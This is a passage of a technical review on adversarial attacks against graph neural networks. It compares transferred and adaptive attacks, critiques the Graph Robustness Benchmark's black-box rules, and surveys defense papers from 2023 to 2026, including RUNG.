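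In evasion, the adaptive attack beats the best transferred attack by at least 0.05 for every model, and by more than 0.2 for GNNGuard and GCN-SVD. In poisoning, the two are within 0.02 of each other for five of the eight models.

Part of the reason is probably that a poisoning attack can't exploit one particular set of trained weights, because the model is retrained on the altered graph. The perturbation has to spoil training more generally, so it should also work on related models. But the adaptive poisoning attacks may also be weaker because they are harder to compute. The one exception among the 16 cases is some evidence for this, since an adaptive attack on the GCN should not do worse than one transferred from Pro-GNN unless the search missed a better perturbation.

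Perturbations can even fail to transfer between two training runs of the same model. The random-seed dependence that hampered the attack on Pro-GNN also appeared on the GCN, though Mujkanovic and colleagues found it was weaker there.

### The best sources

In poisoning, perturbations made for Pro-GNN transferred best to most models. They left the other seven models with an average RAUC of 0.13, compared with 0.14 for perturbations made for Soft-Median-GDC, 0.15 for RGCN and GRAND, and 0.18 for the GCN and GCN-Jaccard. This made the GCN, the surrogate in most defense papers, a mediocre choice. GNNGuard's perturbations left an average RAUC of 0.25, and GCN-SVD's were close to harmless at 0.52.

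The ranking is different in evasion. No model is a better source there than the GCN, which averages 0.33, and Pro-GNN is slightly worse at 0.35. So a researcher who wants a strong transfer attack can't rely on the same surrogate in both settings.

The sources in the poisoning matrix are also not independent. Mujkanovic and colleagues started their attack on Pro-GNN from a perturbation found on the GCN, and their attacks on GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC from perturbations found on Pro-GNN. These perturbations may have many edges in common, which would help them transfer among the three defenses. Such overlap doesn't explain why Pro-GNN's perturbations hurt GNNGuard so much more than the GCN's do (0.15 against 0.26).

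Perturbations transfer only partly, even between defenses with a similar design. GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard both remove links between dissimilar nodes. Of the evasion attacks made for other models, the one made for GCN-Jaccard works best against GNNGuard, but it lowers GNNGuard only to 0.36, while an attack made for GNNGuard itself lowers it to 0.15.

The researchers also pooled perturbations from two or three sources. In poisoning, RGCN and Pro-GNN were the strongest pair, or nearly so, for every model. Adding RGCN to Pro-GNN never lowered a score by more than 0.01, but that was enough to bring GRAND to 0.12, slightly below the 0.13 from the attack designed for it. Adding Soft-Median-GDC as a third source strengthened the attack only marginally. In evasion, no combination stood out, and no pair brought GNNGuard below 0.36, because pooling adds little when none of the perturbations target a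 model's weak point.

### Transfer between undefended models

Perturbations transfer much better between closely related models. In *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, for example, a linearized GCN kept only two or three points more accuracy than the GCN that the attacker had optimized against. The paper's four attacks, two evasion and two poisoning, estimate how many edge changes each node can provably withstand and put more weight on the nodes that can withstand the fewest.

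The GCN's clean accuracy was 84%, so the attacks lowered it by 11 to 21 points. If the linearized model also started near 84%, about 73% to 89% of the accuracy loss carried over to the GCN. The attacks also ranked in the same order of strength on both models, which is what makes a surrogate useful. The test covered only four attacks on one graph, but the result is consistent with the near-identical structure of the two models.

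Perturbations computed on a GCN do not transfer well to every undefended model. In the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, PR-BCD with a GCN surrogate was among the strongest attacks on GCNs but lost its advantage on networks that aggregate neighbors differently.

Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) measured transfer in more detail in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*. A graph transformer lets every node use information from every other node, and usually gets information about the links from added inputs such as path lengths. Many of the components that handle these inputs have no usable gradient, so they replaced them with smooth versions during the attack, as the 2022 team had done for GCN-SVD. They attacked five transformers this way, then tested each one on perturbations made for a GCN and for the other four. All the attacks were evasion attacks, and none of the transformers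 had a defense.

The results depended on the task:

- On artificial graphs with six clusters and a single labeled node in each, transferred attacks were strong, and even random changes did a lot of damage. Most of the edges changed by the adaptive attacks touched the labeled nodes. Every model depends on those nodes, so a perturbation that cuts or confuses them works on all of them.
- On a fake-news task, where the attacker adds users to a tree of retweets, the adaptive attacks were clearly stronger in most cases. Perturbations made for one transformer transferred better to another than those made for a GCN, possibly because the transformers are more alike.
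- On discussion threads from Reddit, the adaptive attacks won for all but one of the transformers tested. For a model called SAN, the perturbation from the GCN did more harm than the attack made for SAN. Foth and colleagues suggest that their approximation may have added noise to the gradients or made the search harder.

The cluster task shows that a high transfer rate can come from the data. If a graph has an obvious weak point, any surrogate will lead the attacker to it, so success there is little evidence that the same surrogate would work on another graph. The Reddit result resembles the GCN's in the 2022 poisoning matrix, because in both cases a perturbation made for another model revealed that the adaptive attack was weaker than it could have been.

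### What the perturbations look like

To see why some perturbations transfer and others don't, Mujkanovic and colleagues examined the pairs of nodes that their strongest attacks connected or disconnected. The table gives averages over all budgets, and its first three columns are for global attacks.

| Model attacked | Node degree | Pairs in same class | Jaccard similarity | Deletions, global | Deletions, local |
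|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 2.0 | 2.3% | 0.028 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 2.1 | 2.4% | 0.037 | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| GCN-SVD | 19.9 | 6.1% | 0.025 | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| RGCN | 1.9 | 1.4% | 0.026 | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Pro-GNN | 2.0 | 4.3% | 0.032 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| GNNGuard | 3.2 | 6.8% | 0.095 | 1.2% | 13.9% |
| GRAND | 2.0 | 2.1% | 0.022 | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 2.3 | 12.1% | 0.034 | 1.6% | 17.3% |

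Attacks on GCN-SVD stand out most, because they join nodes with an average degree of about 20, while attacks on every other model join nodes with an average degree of two or three. The links that break GCN-SVD do little harm to other models, probably because an ordinary GCN weights each link by $1/\sqrt{d_id_j}$, which gives links between high-degree nodes little influence. The new link and the self-link add 2 to each node's degree, so a new link between two nodes that each had 20 links before the attack has weight 1/22, compared with 1/4 if each had two.

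Attacks on GNNGuard connect nodes whose features are more than three times as similar as those connected in attacks on the GCN, presumably to get past GNNGuard's similarity filter. An attacker working on a model without such a filter has no reason to choose similar nodes, so GNNGuard can discard many of the links that attacker adds. This would reduce transfer in both directions. Perturbations made against GNNGuard transferred poorly to other models, and GNNGuard resisted most perturbations made against other models in evasion.

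An attacker may have to change little to adapt to GCN-Jaccard. Attacks on it link slightly more similar papers than attacks on the GCN do, but they link papers from the same class just as rarely. So the filter changes which links the attacker adds without stopping links between classes, which it was supposed to catch.

Attacks use deletions more against some defenses than others. In local attacks, deletions make up 2.3% of the changes on the GCN but 13.9% on GNNGuard and 17.3% on Soft-Median-GDC. Both defenses reduce the influence of neighbors that look out of place. This weakens the effect of added links, so it makes sense to cut some of the target's genuine links instead. Additions still make up most of the changes for every model.

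Local attacks on Soft-Median-GDC also choose more similar nodes than local attacks on the GCN do, but global attacks barely do. Mujkanovic and colleagues plausibly suggest that the robust mean gives little weight to a single dissimilar neighbor because it looks like an outlier, but an attacker who changes many edges across the graph can shift what counts as an outlier.

### Do attacks leave a fixed trace?

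Several defenses, including Pro-GNN, are based on the idea that attacks leave a recognizable trace. The statistics above show that the trace depends partly on which model was attacked.

The singular values support the same conclusion. Attacks on GCN-SVD shift toward disturbing the large ones, often called low frequencies because they belong to broad patterns that many nodes share. Attacks on the undefended GCN can disturb these too. Mujkanovic and colleagues saw this on both graphs when they changed 7.5% of the edges with the fast gradient attack and PGD, whereas the Pro-GNN paper had studied Metattack. So even for the same model, which singular values an attack disturbs can depend on the algorithm that searches for the edges.

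The attacks also differed in how often they deleted links. Deletions made up about a fifth of the changes in the original Metattack experiments, but only about one in a thousand in the 2022 global attacks on the GCN. Some of the difference may be because only Metattack had to preserve the degree distribution.

Earlier work suggests that changes to the large singular values would be noticeable. But Mujkanovic and colleagues say it is unclear how a defender could use this without the clean graph, or at least some knowledge of what its spectrum should look like. Under poisoning, the defender has only the altered graph.

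The global attacks did share one pattern across all eight models. At least 88% of their pairs consist of papers from different classes, whereas about 80% of Cora's real links join papers of the same class. But the defender doesn't know the test papers' classes, since the task is to predict them. Defenses use word similarity as a stand-in, and GCN-Jaccard shows that an attacker can easily link papers that have similar words but belong to different classes. Past attacks are reliable evidence only of what an attacker did when nothing discouraged it.

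### A fixed set of graphs as a unit test

Mujkanovic and colleagues published their perturbed graphs and proposed them as a "robustness unit test". In software, a unit test is a small automatic check that a program must pass before anyone relies on it. The designer of a new defense runs it on the published graphs and checks whether any of them eliminate its advantage. The test treats the model as a black box, so it requires no gradients or custom attack. Their project page describes the result as a "first glance" at robustness.

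The unit test is another fixed set of graphs attacked in advance, much like the files released with Pro-GNN. It is more varied, because its perturbations target eight different models and come from several algorithms. More importantly, its scores are meant only for rejecting defenses, whereas papers that used the Pro-GNN files often presented a high score as evidence of robustness. As with any transferred attack, a failure refutes a claim of robustness without anyone having to design a new attack. A pass doesn't confirm the claim, so the defense still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

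GCN-SVD is an example of how misleading a pass can be. Mujkanovic and colleagues imagine that someone has just invented it and tests it on the collection without the graphs made for GCN-SVD. They say it would partially pass. In the matrix, the strongest perturbations made for other models leave it with an RAUC of 0.14 in poisoning and 0.25 in evasion. Combining perturbations from two of those models lowers these to 0.13 and 0.22. The lowest scores for the undefended GCN are 0.10 and 0.21, so GCN-SVD would seem about as robust as a GCN, or slightly more so. Under an adaptive attack, it scores 0.02 in both settings.

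The same exercise with the other defenses gives mixed results. In poisoning, perturbations made for other models would have given nearly correct estimates of robustness for RGCN, Pro-GNN, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. In evasion, they would have made every defense look more robust than it is. GNNGuard would have scored 0.36, well above the GCN, but an attack designed for GNNGuard lowers its score to 0.15.

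The collection also shares some limits with the older files. It covers only edge changes on two small citation graphs, and its poisoning perturbations were optimized for particular training splits. If designers adjust their defenses until they pass, the collection will also become development data, and passing will be even weaker evidence of robustness.

The published graphs are least useful for testing defenses built on new principles, where a designer might most want help. They probe weaknesses of the GCN and seven older defenses, so a new defense that closely resembles one of these may well share its weakness and fail the test. A defense that works differently may have a weakness that none of the graphs exploits, as GCN-SVD would have had.

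## The Graph Robustness Benchmark and its black-box rules

A year before the 2022 re-evaluation, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) tried to replace ad hoc robustness tests with a more reliable standard. Their *Graph Robustness Benchmark* provided a common set of graphs, attacks, defenses and rules, with public leaderboards. It fixed several faults in earlier tests, but it kept the transfer attack and required that the attacker not know the defense.

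### Faults in the earlier tests

Zheng and colleagues objected that researchers tested their methods under inconsistent settings. If one paper measures poisoning and another measures evasion, with different splits and budgets, their results can't be compared. The test graphs were also tiny, and many papers were vague about the threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and may change.

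Researchers used small graphs partly because larger ones required too much computing power. Metattack scores every pair of nodes, and Pro-GNN learns a weight for every pair. The adjacency matrix has about 6 million cells for the released version of Cora and about 435 billion for a graph with 660,000 nodes. Storing one four-byte number per cell of the larger matrix would take 1.7 terabytes. Methods that work this way can't run on a large social network, so results on Cora give little evidence about whether anyone could defend one.

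The benchmark grew out of the 2020 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest, where teams in one track attacked and defended a large citation graph. Guan, Zou and Zhao collected the entries for later research in *Graph Injection Adversarial Attack & Defense Dataset*, and Zou went on to co-author the benchmark. The organizers judged each defense by its average result against the three attacks that hurt it most, so a team could not do well by stopping only one kind of attack.

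The benchmark made a standing test out of the kind of contest in which entrants had to prepare without seeing their opponents' methods. Pham, Pham and Dang describe one team's entry in *Graph Adversarial Attacks and Defense*. The team's attack first changed the graph's structure at random, then kept it fixed and used gradients to adjust the features. For its defense, the team filtered and normalized the features, trained several GCNs and picked those that were most accurate and held up best against its own attack.

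### What each side knows and may do

The README file in THUDM's *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021), the code repository kept by a Tsinghua University group, describes the main scenario with four terms:

- **Black-box:** neither the attacker nor the defender knows which method the other uses.
- **Evasion:** the model trains on trusted data, and the attack comes afterwards.
- **Inductive:** the validation and test nodes are absent from the graph during training.
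- **Injection:** the attacker adds new nodes and can't alter existing ones.

The rules let the attacker see the whole graph and all labels except those of the test nodes, but not the model or its defenses. The defender sees the training and validation parts of the graph, and must then classify the test nodes without knowing which of their neighbors are fake.

The page for THUDM's GRB software package gives the example of a platform that sorts papers by topic. The platform trains a GNN on papers it has already labeled. When new papers arrive, it adds them to the graph and classifies them with the trained model. An attacker could submit fake papers with carefully chosen text and citations.

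Akhondzadeh and colleagues warn that in evasion tests, a model can memorize the test papers' clean links during training. The inductive rule prevents this by keeping the test papers out of the training graph.

Because the benchmark uses evasion attacks, it also does not show how well defenses work against Metattack-style poisoning, the main test in the Pro-GNN paper. Zheng and colleagues chose evasion deliberately. They criticize the poisoning setting and the limits that earlier attacks observed to stay unnoticed, such as keeping the degree distribution close to that of the original graph. This limit seems unlikely to fool a defender, who would need the original graph to make the comparison and could simply use that graph instead.

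### Changing edges and injecting nodes

In an injection attack, the perturbation consists of new nodes with their features and links, instead of changes to links between existing nodes. Write $A$ and $X$ for the original adjacency matrix and features. The attacked graph is

$$A'=\begin{pmatrix}A & B\\ B^\top & C\end{pmatrix},\qquad X'=\begin{pmatrix}X\\ X_{\text{new}}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $B$ holds the links between old and new nodes, $C$ the links among the new ones, and $X_{\text{new}}$ the new nodes' features. The block $A$ is unchanged. The budget limits the number of new nodes and the number of links per new node, and the new features must stay within a set range. In the README's example, an attack may add 20 nodes with up to 20 links each and feature values between −0.9 and 0.9.

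THUDM justifies the focus on injection by arguing that creating fake accounts and connecting them to real users is much easier than hacking into other people's accounts. The two kinds of attack also test different weaknesses. An attacker who injects nodes can't add or remove links between existing papers, but can choose the features of every new neighbor. This makes it easier to evade a filter that deletes links between dissimilar papers, because the attacker can make a fake paper resemble its target.

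Injection also scales better than edge modification, because the attacker searches over the links and features of a few hundred or thousand new nodes and doesn't have to score every pair of existing nodes. The benchmark's developers added seven edge modification attacks in August 2021, with a separate scenario for them.

### Five graphs and three levels of difficulty

The five datasets range from a revised version of Cora to an academic graph more than 30 times the size of Pubmed, the largest graph released with Pro-GNN.

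| Dataset | Nodes represent | Nodes | Edges | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grb-cora | papers | 2,680 | 5,148 | 7 |
| grb-citeseer | papers | 3,191 | 4,172 | 6 |
| grb-flickr | photos | 89,250 | 449,878 | 7 |
| grb-reddit | posts | 232,965 | 11,606,919 | 41 |
| grb-aminer | papers | 659,574 | 2,878,577 | 18 |

To build the test sets, Zheng and colleagues ranked the nodes by degree and excluded the 5% with the fewest links and the 5% with the most. They divided the rest into three equal groups by degree and drew test nodes amounting to 10% of the graph from each. The low-degree test nodes form the "easy" set (easy to attack), the middle ones the "medium" set, and the high-degree ones the "hard" set. A fourth set, "full", combines all three.

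The split is there because a GNN averages over a node's neighbors, so a single fake neighbor makes up much more of the input to a paper with two links than to one with fifty. Mujkanovic and colleagues later found that in their local attacks, the budget needed to flip a node usually grew in proportion to its degree. In their global attacks, however, nodes of all degrees failed at about the same rate. So the three levels make sense, but how much they differ will depend on the attack.

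The split clearly improves on the released Nettack files, which cover only test nodes with more than ten links. Leaderboard readers can check whether a defense protects poorly connected nodes or only those that were already hard to attack.

### The weighted score

Every defense faces every attack, which gives a table of accuracies. To rank the defenses, Zheng and colleagues sort each one's accuracies from lowest to highest, $s_1\le s_2\le\dots\le s_n$, and compute

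$$s_{\text{weighted}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,s_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{1/i^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}1/k^2}.$$

The most damaging attack gets the largest weight, the second most damaging gets a quarter of that, and the third gets a ninth. With five attacks, the weights are about 0.683, 0.171, 0.076, 0.043 and 0.027.

The effect is easiest to see with invented accuracies for two defenses under five attacks.

| Defense | Accuracies, lowest first | Plain average | Average of worst three | Weighted score |
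|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 66, 67, 68, 69 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 55.3 |
| B | 60, 61, 62, 63, 64 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 60.6 |

Defense A has the better average, but one attack succeeds against it. Under the KDD Cup's rule, the two defenses would tie. The weighted score puts Defense B more than five points ahead, which is reasonable because an attacker can choose the attack that works.

To rank attacks, the benchmark reverses the sort order, giving the largest weight to the highest accuracy that any defense keeps under the attack. A lower weighted total is better. An attack therefore ranks poorly if it greatly reduces the accuracy of four weak models but doesn't affect the best one.

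The weighted score is still higher than the lowest accuracy, which is the tightest upper bound on worst-case accuracy in the table. Defense A scores 55.3 although one attack cut its accuracy to 50%. Adding an ineffective attack can even raise the score without providing any evidence that the defense is more robust. If a sixth attack left A at 69%, its score would rise from 55.3 to 55.6.

### The grb-aminer leaderboard

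On the largest graph, a graph attention network (GAT) with adversarial training ranks first. It classifies 67.93% of the test papers correctly with no attack and 67.69% under the strongest attack, a loss of 0.24 points.

A standard architecture trained with a standard method loses almost no accuracy under attack, on a graph of realistic size. This could mean that the problem is nearly solved, but a small loss can have other causes, and the rest of the leaderboard helps to tell them apart.

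The defense may be strong. Adversarial training repeatedly adds hostile nodes to the model's graph, and the model learns to classify the real nodes anyway. GAT can do this by giving suspicious neighbors less weight. The 2022 re-evaluation tested no adversarially trained models, so it provides no reason to dismiss this one.

Another possibility is that the attacks are weak, and the ranking of the attacks points that way. The list includes an attack that injects nodes at random. It ranks above two gradient-based attacks:

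- FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) moves the features one step in the direction that the gradient indicates.
- PGD here does the same over many smaller steps.

In the benchmark's versions of both attacks, new nodes attach to the graph at random, much as in the KDD Cup entry by Pham and colleagues, and the attacker uses gradients only to choose the new nodes' features. Choosing harmful features takes extra work, yet these attacks do less damage than random injection.

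FGSM and PGD take their gradients from a surrogate model rather than the model under attack. Zheng and colleagues used a GCN as the surrogate for every attack, so the two methods produce features meant to confuse a GCN. The ranking gives most weight to the most robust models, which are also the ones that differ most from an undefended GCN. FGSM and PGD may well do much more harm than random injection to a GCN, but the surrogate's gradients seem to be of little use against the leading defenses.

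The training method may add to this. Adversarial training in the benchmark uses nodes injected by FGSM, so the top model has trained on the same type of attack used to test it. PGD is the multi-step version of FGSM. Random features might differ more from the training attacks, which would explain why they do more damage. Pro-GNN had a more serious form of this problem, since its designers studied Metattack and then tested on it. The problem is milder here because the training attack targets the model being trained, and because the leaderboard also includes attacks designed specifically for injection. These include TDGIA, which searches the graph's structure for the best places to attach new nodes, and SPEIT, from the team that won the KDD Cup track. But their perturbations also come from a GCN.

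A third possible cause is the budget. On the full grb-aminer test set, the attacker may inject 1,500 fake papers with up to 100 links each. These 150,000 links equal about 5% of the graph's edges, but the test set has almost 198,000 papers, so there is less than one new link per test paper. A new link can also affect papers two steps away, and the average paper has nearly nine links, but the effect weakens with distance. The attacker therefore has to give each target very few links or give up on most of the targets.

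Random injection, FGSM and PGD all work within the same limits, so the budget alone can't explain why random injection beats the other two. Most likely, the adversarially trained GAT resists this kind of attack to some degree, and the attacks transferred from a GCN are too weak to show how much. Attacking the trained GAT directly, at the same budget and then at larger ones, would mostly settle the question.

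### The case for an attacker who does not know the defense

There is a good argument for the benchmark's black-box rules. A bank doesn't publish its fraud detector, so someone trying to fool it has no copy of the trained weights. An attack that needs the detector's gradients assumes an opponent who may not exist. In *Black-box Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Di and colleagues likewise call attacks impractical if they require the node labels and the model's parameters. Mujkanovic and colleagues concede in a footnote that transfer attacks matter for security, because a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data.

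An attacker who has only one chance and doesn't know the defense also needs an attack that works against many. The benchmark measures this directly by running each attack against the whole list of defenses and giving the most credit for hurting the hardest ones. A perturbation designed around the low-rank step of GCN-SVD would be very effective against that model but nearly useless elsewhere, as the 2022 transfer results showed.

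Leaderboards also have a practical reason to prefer a fixed set of attacks. If every defense faces the same attacks, a new entry needs only a few runs, and its score can't be attributed to differences in attacker effort. Adaptive attacks take days of expert work for some defenses, and the quality of that work varies, so a defense could rank higher because the person attacking it gave up early.

### The reply from Kerckhoffs' principle

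The usual answer comes from cryptography, and Zheng and colleagues appeal to it. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote on military ciphers, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows its full design. Only the key should need to be secret, because it is easy to change after a leak. A cipher that relies on a secret design stops being secure once someone reveals that design.

For GNNs, the principle is a reason not to treat the black-box score as a measure of robustness. The defenses on the leaderboard come from published papers with public code, and according to THUDM's README, the benchmark includes a script that downloads the trained models' weights. Anyone can therefore attack these models directly, and the attacker is ignorant of the defense only because the test's rules require it.

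A company's trained weights could be treated as the key, since they can stay secret while the design is known. An attacker who knows the design still has much more than the benchmark allows, because they can train a copy of the defense and attack the copy. Attackers broke GCN-SVD this way in the 2022 poisoning experiments, where they had to use copies because the final weights didn't exist until the defender trained on the altered graph.

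An attacker who can watch the model's responses may not even need to know its design. The brute-force search in the 2022 study, for example, only had to run the defended model. A fraudster who can open accounts and see which ones get blocked has a crude form of the same access. The term "black-box" often includes attackers like these, who submit inputs and learn from the outputs. The perturbations on the benchmark's leaderboards come from a GCN and use no such feedback, so they represent only the weakest kind of black-box attacker.

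Mujkanovic and colleagues also argue that a model able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge is less likely to have a weakness left for a real attacker to find, and that testing this way may spare its owner an arms race with attackers. Withstanding current transfer attacks doesn't offer this protection, because a later attacker can use a different surrogate. In their survey of related work, they write that the benchmark "also only studies transfer attacks", the same limitation they criticize in other papers.

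The leaderboard is useful for choosing a model to deploy because it estimates how models would fare against today's general-purpose attacks from people who know nothing about those models. But it gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, which may be lower by an unknown amount. Arguing that black-box attacks are realistic doesn't make the leaderboard a measure of worst-case accuracy. That argument also needs evidence about real attackers, such as what they know and how often they get to try, and a citation graph provides none.

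### Compared with the fixed graphs

The benchmark is better than the files released with Pro-GNN in almost every respect except the one that inflated the results.

| | Graphs released with Pro-GNN | Graph Robustness Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Largest graph | 19,717 nodes | 659,574 nodes |
| Timing | poisoning | evasion |
| Test nodes present in training | yes | no |
| Attacker's changes | edges | new nodes, or edges |
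| Degrees of test nodes | above 10 in the Nettack files | three separate levels |
| Attacks behind one ranking | one | several, weighted toward the worst |
| Model used to compute the attacks | linearized GCN | undefended GCN |
| New attack for each defense | no | no |

The last two rows are enough to reintroduce the old bias against the undefended GCN. Using several attacks helps less than it seems to, because they all use the same surrogate and may miss the same weaknesses.

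The benchmark also kept precomputed attacks, which THUDM offers for download along with the datasets and saved models. This makes the results easy to reproduce, but researchers can develop their defenses on these files too. The rule that the defender doesn't know the attack is hard to enforce when both the attack code and its output are public. Ngo and colleagues, who released their own benchmark in 2026, also criticized the Graph Robustness Benchmark's coverage.

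Unlike a fixed set of pre-attacked graphs, a leaderboard can accept new attacks from anyone. If researchers had kept attacking the top models year after year, the scores would have come closer to worst-case performance, even under black-box rules. This requires people to submit attacks and someone to run them.

### Whether anyone still maintains it

Zheng and colleagues promised to keep the benchmark going, and the README says the team will check a submission within a week, but public records suggest that this work has stopped. The newest entry in the README's list of updates is from 8 November 2021. A record of THUDM's repository, last refreshed in December 2024, shows seven open issues and no code changes after 6 November 2023, though nobody had formally archived the project at that point. The project was small, with 154 code changes by four people.

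The installable package looks even older. The Python Package Index offers THUDM's software as version 0.1.0, which the README also lists as current. The package's description covers only the injection scenario, so it seems to predate the modification attacks of August 2021. The package also requires PyTorch 1.8.0, from early 2021, so rerunning the leaderboard means rebuilding a software environment from that time.

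These records show no sign of active maintenance in 2026, although the leaderboard website may still accept entries. The rankings are best read as results from the benchmark's early years. GAT's score of 67.69%, for example, is still based on the attacks listed then and doesn't measure how the model would do against the stronger attacks published since.

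## What defense papers report since 2022

Since the 2022 re-evaluation, some designers have attacked their own defenses before publishing them. Others still report accuracy under Metattack and Nettack at the attack budgets used in the 2020 Pro-GNN paper. A few do both, and the same model's accuracy can differ by almost 20 points between the two tests.

### Eight papers from 2023 to 2026

Three of the papers attack the finished defense with a standard gradient method. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, study adversarial training, the one large category of defenses the 2022 team left out. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* presents RUNG, a network that ignores a node's neighbors when their features differ too much from its own. Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*,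 train a separate network to repair the graph before an ordinary GNN classifies the nodes.

*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds artificial labeled nodes to an attacked graph to give a GNN more to learn from. Its main tables use standard attacks at fixed budgets, and a shorter test uses a version of Metattack adapted to the defense.

The other four use Metattack, Nettack or both. Aslan and colleagues test their β-GNN, which combines a GNN with a feature-only network. *Personalized Layer Selection for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) is mainly about choosing how far each node's neighborhood should extend, with robustness as a secondary question. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) examines how accuracy varies with node degree. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) proposes a way to clean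 a graph without any training.

| Paper | Attacks in its robustness comparisons |
|---|---|
| Gosch and colleagues | PR-BCD and a variant, LR-BCD, on the defended model |
| *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* | PGD on the defended model, and PGD transferred from a GCN and other models |
| Lee and Park | PR-BCD and LR-BCD on the defended model; PR-BCD transferred from a GCN to compare graph-cleaning methods |
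| Wang and colleagues | Metattack, Nettack and a third standard attack at fixed budgets; Metattack adapted to the defense |
| *Personalized Layer Selection for Graph Neural Networks* | Metattack with a GCN as surrogate |
| *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* | Metattack with a linearized GCN as surrogate |
| Aslan and colleagues | Metattack at 10% and 20%; Nettack graphs from earlier papers |
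| *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* | Nettack and Metattack |

These papers are a hand-picked sample. The first two are included because they attack defended models directly, and the rest came from searches for the names of particular attacks and test protocols. The sample shows that all these practices exist, but not how common each one is.

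In the last paper in the table, the new method scores 96.5% on Polblogs under Nettack and 82.7% under Metattack. GCN-SVD comes second both times, with 95.4% and 81.3%, and under Metattack it is 18 points ahead of the undefended GCN. Such results can make GCN-SVD look like one of the best defenses available, even though adaptive attacks had pushed it below random guessing on Cora four years earlier, in 2022.

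### RUNG under both kinds of attack

The RUNG paper starts from the observation that Soft-Median, the elastic model and a network called TWIRLS hold up about equally well under adaptive attacks, and it attributes this to a shared principle. A GCN in effect penalizes the squared difference between linked nodes, while these three penalize something close to the absolute difference, which reduces the influence of outliers. But every adversarial edge still shifts the result a little, and the shifts add up as the attack budget grows.

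RUNG caps the penalty. Let $y$ be the distance between the features of two linked nodes, after dividing each by the square root of its degree. The penalty, and the weight that the edge gets as a result, are

$$\rho(y)=\begin{cases}y-\dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma}& y<\gamma\\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2}& y\ge\gamma\end{cases}\qquad\qquad w(y)=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{2y}-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\Big).$$

With $\gamma=3$, the setting in the reported experiments, an edge with $y=1$ gets a weight of 0.33 and one with $y=2$ gets 0.08. Edges with $y \geq 3$ get a weight of zero and have no influence. RUNG recomputes these weights in each of its ten layers.

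The researchers ran PGD on each model directly, and separately tested each model on PGD perturbations transferred from a two-layer GCN. The table shows percent accuracy under global evasion attacks on the graph they call Cora ML.

| Model | Clean | 10%, transferred | 10%, adaptive | 40%, transferred | 40%, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-only network | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
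| Undefended GCN | 85.0 | 70.6 | 69.6 | 49.8 | 48.4 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 83.7 | 74.1 | 68.3 | 59.3 | 49.1 |
| GNNGuard | 83.1 | 78.1 | 70.2 | 69.9 | 51.0 |
| GRAND | 86.1 | 76.4 | 70.7 | 60.1 | 51.9 |
| Soft-Median | 85.0 | 79.0 | 75.5 | 60.4 | 58.1 |
| TWIRLS | 84.2 | 79.7 | 72.9 | 72.8 | 58.7 |
| RUNG | 84.6 | 82.9 | 75.7 | 77.9 | 65.1 |

At the 40% budget, GNNGuard leads the GCN by 20.1 points under the transferred attack but by only 2.6 under the adaptive one. It leads Soft-Median by 9.5 points under the transferred attack but trails it by 7.1 under the adaptive one, so someone choosing between the two defenses from the transferred results would pick the wrong one. The GCN's accuracy barely depends on the type of attack, because the transferred attack's surrogate is another GCN.

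RUNG stays in first place, but its lead over the GCN shrinks from 28.1 points to 16.7. At that budget it is also level with a network that never looks at the links. At 10% it ties with Soft-Median. Its real advantage is in between and in local attacks, where it still classifies 69.3% of the targets correctly when the attacker may change twice as many edges as the target has. Soft-Median keeps 8.7% there. (The feature-only network gets 72.6%.)

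The contrast is even sharper on Citeseer. Transferred perturbations of 40% of the edges lowered RUNG's accuracy only from 74.3% to 74.1%, which makes it look immune. Adaptive perturbations lowered it to 65.3%, below the feature-only network's 67.7%. Soft-Median's accuracies are identical in the two Citeseer tables, probably because of a copying error, so they can't be used for this comparison.

The attack on RUNG may have been too weak, because an edge with zero weight gives PGD no gradient to follow in that layer, and this kind of problem has hidden weaknesses before. It is reassuring that the attack adapted to the cutoff, adding edges between nodes with small feature differences, which the cutoff lets through. The attack also did more damage than any of the perturbations transferred from the other models. Still, it was largely the standard PGD of the 2022 study, and a search designed around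 the cutoff might find more weaknesses.

### Gradient attacks that fit in memory

PGD stores a number for every pair of nodes, which takes about 115 gigabytes on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 papers. RUNG's designers therefore switched to PR-BCD for that graph. With 10% of the edges changed, RUNG's accuracy was 61.2%, Soft-Median's was 50.1% and the GCN's was 41.8%.

PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent) saves memory by looking at only a small part of the matrix at a time. Gosch and colleagues describe the steps:

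1. Draw a random block of possible edge changes and ignore all the others.
2. Follow the gradient to give each change in the block a value between 0 and 1.
3. Adjust the values so that their total stays within the budget.
4. Throw out the changes with the lowest values, draw new ones in their place and repeat.

At the end, the attack draws whole edges using the values as probabilities. Memory use depends on the block size instead of the square of the number of nodes. The attacker needs only a model that passes gradients back to the edges, so switching from a GCN to a defended model can be as simple as giving the code a different network. PyTorch Geometric, a widely used GNN library, includes an implementation, so attacking the finished defense is almost as convenient as downloading a perturbed graph.

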